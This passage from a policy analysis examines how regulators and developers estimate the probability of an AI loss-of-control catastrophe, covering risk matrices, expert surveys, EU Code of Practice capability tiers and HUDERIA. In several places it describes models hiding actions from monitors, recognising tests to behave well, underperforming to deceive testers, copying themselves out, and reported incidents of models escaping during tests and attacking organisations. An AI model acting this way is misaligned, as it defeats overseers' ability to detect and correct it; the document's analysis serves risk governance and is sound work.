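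This works well when engineers know how often each part fails. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that engineers cannot break a modern AI model into parts in the same way, and that a model may develop ways to fail that no diagram includes. They compare the task to modelling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

#### The AI version

Their own method, published in April 2025, keeps the sequences but replaces exact probabilities with bands. Assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, its knowledge, its means of acting on the world and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they write scenarios that end in harm, then give each scenario one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, most of which span a factor of ten. A spreadsheet converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9.

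B's million deaths put it in the fourth severity level, which covers 40,000 to 3.5 million deaths. The three experts' estimates come to about 1 in 200, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2 million over five years. These fall into three different likelihood levels and give risk levels of 6, 4 and 3. This improves on the British risk register, whose grid puts the two lower estimates in the same cell. Oddly, the scale still has no likelihood level between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. Any harm less likely than 1 in a trillion gets a risk level of zero, whatever its severity.

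To estimate a scenario's likelihood, assessors multiply the probabilities of its steps. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified formula:

*P*(harmful scenario) = *P*(capability exists) × *P*(misuse | capability exists) × *P*(harm | misuse)

The vertical bar means "given that". For loss of control, the middle step would be the model acting against its operators' instructions, rather than a person misusing it. The table below gives invented probabilities for one such pathway over five years.

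| Step | Estimated in isolation | Estimated given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| The model is able to operate outside its developer's control | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| It acts seriously against its operators' instructions | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Monitoring misses this | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| The operators fail to regain control | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| A million people die | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| All five steps | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 4,000 |

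The middle column is wrong if the steps have a common cause. Monitoring may catch nine out of ten ordinary faults, but a model that can escape and has started acting against instructions is probably better than average at hiding what it is doing. If nobody notices for weeks, regaining control becomes harder too. Changing just those two entries makes the catastrophe 25 times as likely. Dependence between the steps can also lower the probability, for example if a frightening early incident leads the developer to tighten its controls.

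Capability tests provide evidence about the first step, and developers' records of incidents provide evidence about the second, but almost nothing measures the last step. For the step of getting past a safeguard, Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a red team that succeeds 30% of the time. An assessor would treat that result as partial evidence after checking how realistic the test conditions were.

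An assessor can sometimes avoid relying on the weakly supported steps. If the model clearly lacks an ability that the whole pathway requires, the pathway is improbable regardless of the later steps. This is probably the most convincing way to justify a low estimate, but poor testing can undermine it. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a failed attempt to bring out a capability does not prove that the model lacks it.

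#### How the method can mislead

Assessors can make almost any scenario look improbable by adding steps. Ten steps with a 50% chance each give a combined probability of about 1 in 1,000, though few people would find those odds reassuring for any single step. Splitting a scenario distorts the estimate unless the assessor re-estimates each step's probability assuming all the earlier steps have happened, which becomes difficult after the first few.

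Missing pathways also make the total too low. A model might cause B through a cyber-attack, a pathogen or a route nobody has thought of, and the probability of B is the probability that at least one of these occurs. If there were 100 separate pathways, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance, the total would be close to 1 in 1,000. The spreadsheet would not show this, because its summary gives the highest risk level among the scenarios and does not add up their probabilities. Wisakanto and colleagues had a sensible reason for using the maximum, which was to keep milder scenarios from diluting the worst one.

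Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately lean towards caution elsewhere. When team members disagree, each explains their reasoning, and the team then adopts the highest estimate that remains well justified. For B, this rule could replace three experts' conflicting estimates with a single figure of 1 in 1,000 a year. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that the results may not be perfectly reproducible and that estimates for unprecedented events are hard to validate. Their spreadsheet was still in early user testing when they described it.

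### What 272 experts estimated

When an event has never happened, assessors usually ask experts to estimate its probability. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a recent large example. It is a Delphi study, a survey in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 AI experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

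The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, and experts rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was within five years. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would carry on as they were, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

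"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. B is at the threshold for deaths. But a financial crash in which nobody died could also qualify, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that harms at these thresholds may not be equally bad.

The experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming organisations and governments carried on as they were. None of the risks was exactly loss of control, but the closest was probably AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones, at about 17%. The average for "dangerous capabilities" was 21.5%, but that category also covers people misusing a model. With pragmatic efforts, these two averages fell to about 9% and 12%.

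If spread evenly, a 17% chance over five years is about 3.7% a year, nearly 40 times the highest of the three invented estimates for B. Part of the difference may come from the broader definition of catastrophe. The average also doesn't show how deep the disagreement was. Some comments that the organisers showed to participants called deception by AI models well demonstrated, while others doubted that AI has goals of its own.

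#### How far to trust the averages

Saeri and colleagues warn that their percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. The participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. Some had volunteered for the study, and volunteers may be more worried about AI risk than their colleagues. Each also rated the dangers closest to their own work.

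Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The threshold for a catastrophe in these estimates was 800 million deaths instead of one million, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Some of the gap may also be due to who answered, since earlier research found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction.

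The superforecasters' record doesn't show that they are right about catastrophes. It comes mostly from questions about fairly frequent events that resolved within a few years, and skill at those questions may not carry over to an unprecedented event. Nobody can check either group's calibration on catastrophes, because there are no outcomes to compare with the forecasts. Eighteen risks at 10% or more also don't add up to a nearly certain catastrophe, since the same event might count under several headings, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it was that at least one would occur.

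The study is better evidence against very low figures than for any particular high one. Someone who puts the chance of B at 1 in 10 million a year has to explain why so many people who study the subject are wrong by such a large factor. They may be able to, but their argument might itself contain a mistake.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to believe after reading a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They reply that the report gives only the probability on the assumption that its argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe, *A* means that the argument is sound and ¬*A* means that it is flawed, the full probability is:

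*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | ¬*A*) × *P*(¬*A*)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The risk from a flawed argument is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own estimate of one in a billion, so nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. Expertise does not remove the problem either. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons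 and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

#### The particle collider

The main case is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, some people feared that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole planet into more of the same. One influential analysis put the probability below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. It relied on the fact that natural cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, apparently without destroying stars.

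The argument had about 30 steps. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. For the overall risk to stay near 2 in a billion, the chance of disaster after such an error would have to be below about 1 in a million, and nothing in the analysis supported that figure.

After the collider had been running for five years, researchers found a flaw in its safety case. The case relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but people can only observe a planet that has survived, even if most planets like it have not. The corrected estimate was even lower, at under one in a trillion a year, but nobody knew during those five years that the mistake was harmless.

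#### Objections

Doubt about an argument that puts the probability of a disaster close to zero should raise the estimate. Ord and colleagues agree that mistakes can generally go in either direction, but when an estimate is already that low, almost any other value would be higher. For the same reason, doubt about an argument that disaster is nearly certain would lower the probability.

The argument also seems to count against ordinary acts such as dropping a pencil, since nobody can completely rule out that this will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible mechanism, so *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. This reply is weaker for AI, because people describe mechanisms by which either releasing a model or holding it back could lead to disaster, and those risks may not cancel out.

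The most serious difficulty is estimating *P*(*X* | ¬*A*), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it, and the formula can't supply that judgement. The value may be tiny if the danger was fanciful to begin with, in which case the formula's second term hardly matters.

#### Applying the formula to B

The least worried expert puts B at 1 in 10 million a year. If there is a 1% chance that this expert's reasoning is flawed, and the best guess in that case is the most worried expert's 1 in 1,000, the combined probability is about 1 in 100,000. This is a hundred times the original estimate and almost equal to the middle estimate. The same adjustment leaves the most worried expert's estimate at about 1 in 1,000, unless a flaw in that expert's reasoning would imply a very different probability.

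A second argument can lower the estimate again. If it also has a 1% chance of a flaw, and the two arguments are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. B's combined probability then falls to about 1 in 5 million. Ord and colleagues praise a later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for combining arguments this way, with each covering the case where the previous one fails.

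Independent safety arguments are hard to make for AI models. A developer might argue that its model can't escape, because it failed every test of the relevant skills, and that it wouldn't try to, because it behaved well in every trial. Both arguments could fail together if the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour.

### Is a poor number better than none?

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper about risky experiments, uses the work of Ord and colleagues to argue that very low probability estimates are not robust. It reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. A misplaced digit in the calculation is far more likely than that. The size of such a figure mostly reflects scientists' confidence in a theory, but a judge or minister may take it as a measurement of the danger.

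*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough probability estimates. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned NASA before the fatal 1986 launch even though they, too, had no large statistical trials to draw on. Probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and come from experts' qualitative judgements, but people have to use them when they can't avoid a choice. For example, a developer has to decide whether to release a model even if it refuses to estimate the model's risk.

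A developer that sets a safety limit without estimating a probability still accepts some risk. If it stops work when its model passes a certain test of dangerous skills, it has accepted whatever risk exists just below that level. Raman and colleagues observe that such capability limits can contain an unstated tolerance for risk. Outsiders will find an unwritten tolerance harder to dispute than a stated figure such as 1 in 10,000, and the developer's own staff may not realise that they disagree about it.

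People often quote numbers without their caveats. Many readers will probably see the Delphi study's 10% without the note on calibration, and a developer could quote a low figure without its caveats too. Wisakanto and colleagues use bands partly to avoid false precision, and they require written evidence and assumptions for each one. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Raman and colleagues similarly want "good, not perfect" thresholds, and recommend qualitative assessments as well as risk estimates.

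Both sides could probably accept bands with reasons attached. They would still disagree about whether a low estimate should ever be enough to decide the matter, and the critics have the better case. A rough estimate of 1 in 1,000 a year for B is a good reason to pay for better monitoring, even if the true figure is several times lower. A rough estimate of 1 in 10 million might persuade a developer to do nothing, but a 1% chance of a flaw in the reasoning can be enough to raise that estimate a hundredfold. Before relying on the estimate, the developer would need at least one other argument that doesn't depend on the same tests.

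## The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must estimate the probability of losing control of a model, but they decide whether to release it mainly by what it can do. A developer therefore can't clear a model merely by estimating the chance of Harm B, the loss of control that kills a million people, at 1 in 10 million a year, and an estimate of 1 in 1,000 wouldn't necessarily stop the release.

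### The duties and the signatories

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computation. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the chapter, they warn that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years.

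The Act states the duties in general terms, and the Code sets out a procedure for meeting them. The European Commission (2025) says developers can rely on the safety chapter to comply with the systemic-risk duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may also comply in other ways. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the chapter as a minimum standard that may also shape expectations outside Europe.

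OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still meet its duties under the Act, but it has to persuade the Commission that its own method of meeting them is adequate. The Code doesn't cover the benefits agency, which only uses a model.

### From a fixed list to a scenario

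Developers first compile their own list of systemic risks. They must add the four specified risks in Appendix 1.4, including loss of control, even if their own process did not identify them. This requirement has no minimum probability, so a developer can't omit loss of control as far-fetched. An official completing an Article 27 assessment, by contrast, can omit any harm that doesn't seem "likely".

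Measure 2.2 is a single sentence that requires "appropriate" scenarios for each risk and leaves their number and detail to the developer. It doesn't require a worst case or a range of severities. For loss of control, a developer could describe only a model that evades shutdown for an afternoon and disrupts one data centre. That scenario fits the risk, but the assessment would then omit the catastrophic case.

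The AI Office, which enforces these rules within the Commission, would have some grounds to object, because the chapter's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and one afternoon's disruption is a poor basis for doing so. Still, the duty is weaker than the one an American court placed on nuclear regulators in the Diablo Canyon case, which required them to consider the range of effects an attack would be likely to have.

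Under Measure 3.3, developers turn the scenarios into a risk model, which specifies the pathways that could lead to the harm. The risk model resembles the event trees that engineers draw for nuclear plants, except that the Code doesn't require a probability for each branch. For B, one pathway might be that a model hides its actions, monitoring misses them, and operators can't shut the model down. A developer could end the pathway there, without specifying how anyone would die.

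The Code's requirements for evidence are stricter. Developers must gather information that doesn't depend on the model, such as incident databases, forecasts and expert panels. They must also test the model with methods that are at least state of the art, and Appendix 3 requires them to minimise the risk that it deliberately performs badly to deceive its testers. Independent evaluators must normally test it too. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which constrains a product launch but is a short time for observing rare behaviour.

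The Code's recitals, which set out its principles, could undercut this by calling for scrutiny in proportion to the risk. A developer that starts with a low estimate of loss-of-control risk can argue for a lighter assessment, which is then less likely to prove the estimate wrong. Another recital invokes the precautionary principle for risks that can't be fully assessed with the available data, but it only calls for developers to extrapolate trends when they identify risks. It includes no guidance on what to do with an estimate that ranges over a factor of ten thousand.

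### When one word counts as an estimate

Measure 3.4 requires developers to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk, which makes the Code a hybrid format. The estimate may be a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or something else adequate, and it may be in words or numbers. The Code gives three examples, which differ greatly in how much they would preserve about B:

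| Format in the Code | Possible entry for B | What a reader could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative score | "Moderate" | Neither the probability nor the death toll |
| Qualitative matrix | "Probability: unlikely" and "impact: high" | That the harm is grave, but not which expert's estimate the developer believes |
| Quantitative matrix | 0.00001% to 0.1% a year; one million deaths | The death toll and the full range of expert estimates |

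The score is the weakest because it merges probability and severity, which the same Measure requires developers to estimate. "Moderate" could mean a tiny probability of a million deaths or a brief outage that is almost certain. A reader who disagrees with the developer's probability estimate can't substitute another and recalculate the score. Even the Canadian questionnaire lets readers trace the points behind its total.

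Measure 3.4 also requires "at least state-of-the-art risk estimation methods", and the glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice. Such a method could still produce a one-word result, because this requirement concerns how the developer reaches the estimate, not its format, which the first requirement covers. But a developer whose staff had simply agreed on "moderate" in a meeting would have trouble showing that they had used a state-of-the-art method.

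The chapter doesn't specify what event or time period the estimate should cover, so a developer could report either a risk per customer or a risk per year. The Code's numerical example, which pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros, doesn't give a time period either.

The Model Report, which developers give the AI Office when they release a model, must include the risk estimates, a justification of them, and the assumptions about how people will use the model. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from a model that testers have pushed to its full abilities. That comparison could show how much the safeguards reduce the risk. If the annual probability of B fell from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, the safeguards would remove 90% of it, and an assessor could use that share in a break-even calculation. The assessor could not do this if the report gave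 only a fall from "critical" to "moderate".

The AI Office doesn't approve the report before release. Developers who act in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if they send an interim version on time. The interim version must explain why the risks are acceptable but need not include the estimates. The regulator might therefore not see the developer's probability for B until three weeks after the model's public release.

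### How capability tiers work

Measure 4.1 covers how a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. For loss of control and the other three listed risks, the developer must define "systemic risk tiers", which are levels of model ability tied to required safeguards. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above what the model has reached. For risks outside the list, the developer may use another kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

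Tiers "may additionally incorporate model propensities, risk estimates, and/or other suitable metrics". A propensity is a model's tendency to behave in some way, rather than its ability to do so. Because these metrics are optional, developers can leave the probability of harm out of the tiers. They must still "take into account" the information from the earlier steps, including the risk estimate, in their decision. But the Code sets no probability at which they must stop, and it doesn't specify how much weight the estimate should get.

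Suppose a developer sets these tiers for loss of control:

1. The model can finish a day's computing work without help.
2. In at least half of test runs, it can copy itself to an outside computer and keep running there.
3. It can also do this while the developer's best monitoring is looking for it.

Suppose a new model copies itself in 35% of runs, which seems to put it below Tier 2. The developer must then add a safety margin to allow for improvements after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and safeguards that someone may bypass. If earlier models gained up to 15 percentage points after release as users found better tools, and the test has an error of about 5 points, the developer might lower the Tier 2 threshold by 20 points, from 50% to 30%. The new model would then count as Tier 2, and the developer would need the safeguards for that tier before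 it could justify the release.

Under Measure 4.2, signatories may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. If the risks aren't acceptable, they must add safeguards and assess the model again, and where necessary restrict, withhold or recall it. An assessment under the Code can therefore block a model's development, release or use, unlike an American environmental impact statement or an Article 27 assessment. However, each developer writes its own standard for acceptable risk, and the Code sets no maximum level of risk that applies to every company.

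### The case for tiers

The main advantage is that people can accept the same test result even when they disagree about probability. All three experts who estimated the chance of B could accept that the model copied itself in 35% of runs. They would still differ by a factor of ten thousand on what that implies for the chance of B, but the developer could act without waiting for them to agree.

Developers must also describe the safeguards for each tier in advance, in a document the Code calls a Framework. A team that sets the rule before the test has less room to weaken it when a competitor is about to release a model. An eager manager could lower a probability estimate after seeing the result, and it would be hard to prove the new figure wrong. Gasiola and colleagues' worry about "risk hacking" applies less to a test score that outside evaluators can check.

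Tiers also suit the first step towards B, which is the model's ability to operate outside its developer's control. There is better evidence for this step than for the later ones. A low tier is therefore a safer reason not to act than a low estimate, as long as the tests are good.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider limits on risk more principled than limits on capability but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk would be too much, use this to set capability limits, and then rely mainly on these in everyday decisions. The Code requires the last of these steps but leaves the first optional.

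### What tiers leave out

Without that first step, nobody can tell why Tier 2 begins at half of the test runs rather than a tenth. If a model just below Tier 2 has a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of causing B, the developer has accepted that chance without writing it down. This is the unstated risk tolerance that Raman and colleagues describe. The 20-point safety margin doesn't solve this, because it covers errors in measuring the model's ability, not errors in judging how dangerous that ability is.

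Capability is also an odd measure of loss-of-control risk. When someone uses a model to build a weapon, that person supplies the intention, so it makes sense to focus on what the model can do. When a model escapes its operators' control, its own propensities matter as much as its capabilities. Two models might both copy themselves in 35% of runs when testers tell them to, while only one ever does so unprompted. Developers must consider such propensities in their assessment, but they can define tiers that treat the two models alike.

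There is a case for basing risk tiers on a model's capabilities rather than its behaviour. Testers can often establish that a model is able to do something by getting it to do it once. It is much harder to establish that a model has no hidden tendency to misbehave, especially if it can detect tests, so a tier based on good behaviour might give a developer too much confidence. It is probably best to let bad behaviour move a model up a tier but not let good behaviour move it down.

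The same caution applies to probabilities inside a tier. Suppose a developer places a model in Tier 2 if it can copy itself *and* its estimated annual probability of catastrophe is above 1 in 100,000. On the least worried expert's estimate, a very capable model would never reach the tier, so including the probability would weaken the rule. If the developer wrote *or* instead, either condition alone would trigger the safeguards. The Code's wording seems to allow both versions.

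The tiers also leave out scale. A model has far more chances to act against instructions over a billion tasks than over a million, but its abilities, and hence its tier, are the same in both cases. A tier defined only by test scores can't reflect this difference, though a careful developer would allow for it somewhere, since the Code counts the number of users as a source of risk.

Finally, the developer has to decide whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable, as well as each risk separately. It could combine numerical estimates for loss of control, weapons, cyber-attacks and manipulation, with some care about overlaps, but it can't add up tiers or ratings such as "moderate".

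The Code's best basis for asking about probability is its requirement that developers justify how their use of the tiers ensures that the risks are acceptable. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, so a justification that omits probability is incomplete under that definition. The AI Office could reasonably ask each developer how likely catastrophic harm would be for a model just below the next tier. However, the Code doesn't oblige the Office to ask, and a developer could again answer with a word rather than a number.

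### Comparison with an older model

Appendix 2 relaxes some requirements if a developer can show that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk. The developer must foresee no materially different scenario, find that the new model scores at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The developer then no longer needs independent evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the usual six-monthly updates to its report.

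The appendix doesn't remove the developer's duty to identify loss of control as a risk and estimate it. The reference model used for comparison must normally have gone through the full assessment. The weakness is an exception for models already on the market when the chapter appeared in July 2025. Such a model qualifies without a full assessment if the developer knows it well enough and there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

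Some time on the market is useful evidence about most harms, but a clean record of a year or two is very weak evidence about B. If the older model is safe, that is probably because it lacks the abilities needed for B.

Benchmarks have a related limit, because a new model could match the old one on every test of skill and still have acquired a different tendency in training. Such a difference blocks the exemption if the developer knows of it or arguably has other reasonable grounds for concern. Developers must also add a wide enough safety margin for missing information, so they don't simply benefit from ignorance as they can under Canada's questionnaire. But if a reference model loses its status, they have up to six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment they skipped.

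These problems are less serious for the most advanced models, because a developer's most capable model yet will usually score above the reference model on the benchmarks and so not qualify for the exemption. The exemption mainly helps with smaller or later versions, for which repeating every evaluation would be expensive and produce little new information.

### The plan to pool forecasts

In March 2026, a taskforce of companies that had signed the Code discussed combining their forecasts into an industry-wide view. *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, an account by the civil-society digital policy project CADE, describes the forecasts as estimates of when AI systems might reach higher levels of capability that could pose systemic risks, so they do not give the probability of harm.

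This matches a duty in Measure 1.1. For each risk with tiers, a developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It may draw on forecasts made jointly with other developers. The estimates can be "probability distributions" over dates, which are easy to mistake for estimates of harm. For example, a 40% chance of reaching Tier 2 within a year is not an estimate of what a Tier 2 model would then do.

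Dates help with part of the calculation. The probability that B happens through a Tier 2 model next year is the probability that such a model exists, multiplied by the probability that it causes B if it does. If companies' figures for the first probability range from 20% to 80%, and the experts' figures for the second range over a factor of 10,000, the product could vary by a factor of 40,000. If pooling produced perfect agreement on the first figure, the product could still vary by a factor of 10,000.

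How the forecasts are pooled also matters. Five companies might expect to reach the tier in 6, 9, 12, 18 and 36 months. The average is about 16 months and the median is 12, but if the forecasts are right, the first such model will exist in 6. The earliest date is the relevant one for a danger that a single model anywhere could cause, and people relying on an industry average would have less time to prepare than they thought. Pooling is more useful for identifying a company whose forecast is far later than the others'.

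The taskforce met again on 17 July. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office discussed how information about models' real-world use and behaviour could support monitoring and risk assessments. Neither the Commission nor the companies appear to have published a pooled forecast since March.

Pooled incident records might be more useful than pooled dates for estimating the probability of B. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies itself out of secure storage, within five days of learning that their model was involved. They must also report relevant patterns, which can include data on near misses. With enough of these reports, the AI Office could begin to count how often models act against instructions and how often monitoring detects it, though the reports would not be enough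 to derive the chance of a million deaths.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The systemic-risk duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists loss of human control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address.

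The evaluation unit had 36 people days before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs of the safety chapter had supported a proposal for 100 people in the AI safety unit alone. Because the Code relies on words such as "appropriate", staff have to read each developer's justification closely enough to challenge it, and there are few of them for that task.

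The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the requests went to dozens of companies. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

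By then there had been real incidents to ask about. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Google reported in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, using credentials it took to be within the exercise's scope (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). These cases are evidence about the first stage of B, but they provide much less evidence about the later stages.

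The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests for information in October. Some coverage at the time, including Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), called this an investigation. In December a spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against both companies could open in December or January.

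*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts research activities, and both companies' models escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The exemption matters more for loss of control than for the other three specified risks. Those usually require someone outside the company to get hold of a model and use it to build a weapon, attack a power grid or manipulate voters, whereas operators can lose control of a model before it has any customers. If the exemption covers everything before release, the Commission's powers would begin after one of the likelier times for B to start.

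Signatories to the Code promise to assess risks throughout a model's development and to continue only if the risks are acceptable. Until the full assessment before release, they need only run lighter tests at chosen points. But the Commission fines companies for breaking the AI Act, not the Code. If it opens a case against OpenAI or Anthropic, it will have to decide how far the Act's duty to assess loss of control applies before a model is released. It may also have to decide whether an assessment that calls the risk "moderate" is good enough.

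## Council of Europe guidance and American state laws

Developers that sign the EU's Code must assess loss of control however unlikely they think it is. HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's assessment method, has no such rule, and an organisation that uses it may end the assessment early if the harms it has found look unlikely. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that list a model's escape from human control as a possible cause of catastrophe. California and New York share a definition of catastrophic risk that covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk and sets no numerical threshold for either term.

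### HUDERIA's four ratings

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology* (2024) is voluntary guidance for public bodies and companies, so the benefits agency could use it as well as the model's developer. It has four parts:

1. a context-based risk analysis, known as COBRA, in which the user gathers facts about the system, lists possible harms and rates them provisionally;
2. consultation with people whom the system may affect;
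3. a full risk and impact assessment;
4. a plan for reducing the harms and providing remedies.

Users may change the order or apply only some of the parts.

HUDERIA rates each harm on scale, scope, reversibility and probability. The first three make up severity, as in the United Nations' principles for business, except that scope here also covers how long the effects last. The probability rating makes HUDERIA a hybrid format.

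HUDERIA has no formula for combining the four factors. Users may devise a calculation, a risk matrix or a set of rules, and their choice largely determines how they treat Harm B, the loss of control that kills a million people. If an organisation multiplies severity by probability, B's priority depends on which of the three experts it believes. A rule that puts severity first keeps B under consideration on all three estimates. Either method would be consistent with the guidance.

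The methodology does suggest that users allow for harms that are grave for a few people or slight for many. That is a sensible precaution against averaging, but it doesn't help with B, which is grave for a great many people. B is difficult because of its probability, and the methodology gives no similar advice about harms that are extremely unlikely or of unknown likelihood.

In the full assessment, users consider whether their system could add to wider harm when other organisations run similar systems. This question suits B better than anything in Article 27 of the EU's AI Act because it at least directs users to the combined risk from everyone who relies on the same frontier model, which separate Article 27 assessments miss. The benefits agency would have to get the answer from the model's developer.

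### The early exit

After the provisional ratings, users decide whether to continue, a step HUDERIA calls triage. It is meant to spare users a long procedure for low-risk systems. If a system is unlikely to affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law at all, the remaining parts are unnecessary. HUDERIA adds that users could reach a similar conclusion if the impacts they have identified are "insignificant or unlikely".

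The word "or" is a problem for B because the passage, read literally, lets an organisation stop if a harm is either unlikely or insignificant. A million deaths are not insignificant, but the harm is unlikely in the ordinary sense even at the highest of the three estimates, an annual chance of 1 in 1,000. An organisation could therefore stop whichever estimate it used.

Users who follow the parts in order give B a provisional severity rating before they study severity closely. They do that only in the full assessment, where they consider who would suffer most, whether effects accumulate and how much effort repair would take. An organisation that stops at triage may therefore have recorded "very severe" without working out how people would die or whether anyone could halt the process.

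The same paragraph also supports a more demanding reading, because it states that serious potential impacts may justify consultation and other measures, and B is certainly one. If risk includes severity, a system that might cause B is hard to describe as low-risk. But the wording is permissive on both sides (users "could" stop, and further steps "may" be justified), so the text does not settle whether a harm's severity outweighs its low likelihood.

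Triage also applies to a whole system rather than to each harm, so whether B gets a full assessment can depend on the system's other harms. The benefits agency's claims system wrongly refuses about 1,000 people a year, which is neither insignificant nor unlikely. The agency would therefore go on to the full assessment, which would include B if an official had listed it. If the agency used the same model only to summarise minutes of meetings, B might be the only serious harm listed, and the agency could stop after triage. Yet the chance of losing control of the underlying model hardly depends on which of these tasks the agency uses it for.

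If an organisation could stop before the full assessment only when the harms were both insignificant and unlikely, B would always reach the full assessment. So would every invented catastrophe, unless the Council of Europe also required some credible evidence for the harm. A smaller change would be to require a written reason whenever an organisation stops despite a very severe entry.

Triage includes judging whether the system's benefits outweigh its risks, with attention to any "marginal risk" that the AI adds. This is a fair way for a single agency to treat B, because declining to use the model would barely change the likelihood of B. A developer deciding whether to train or release the model can't make the same argument. HUDERIA also recommends repeated reviews, so assessors who had dropped B could add it back after a serious incident elsewhere.

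### Two paragraphs on probability

The Council of Europe gives users numbered questions about scale and scope, but its section on probability has two short paragraphs and no questions. The first paragraph defines the task as estimating how likely an impact is, using qualitative judgement, quantitative analysis and an understanding of the context. It doesn't specify a period, so one user can report the chance per year and another the chance per decision.

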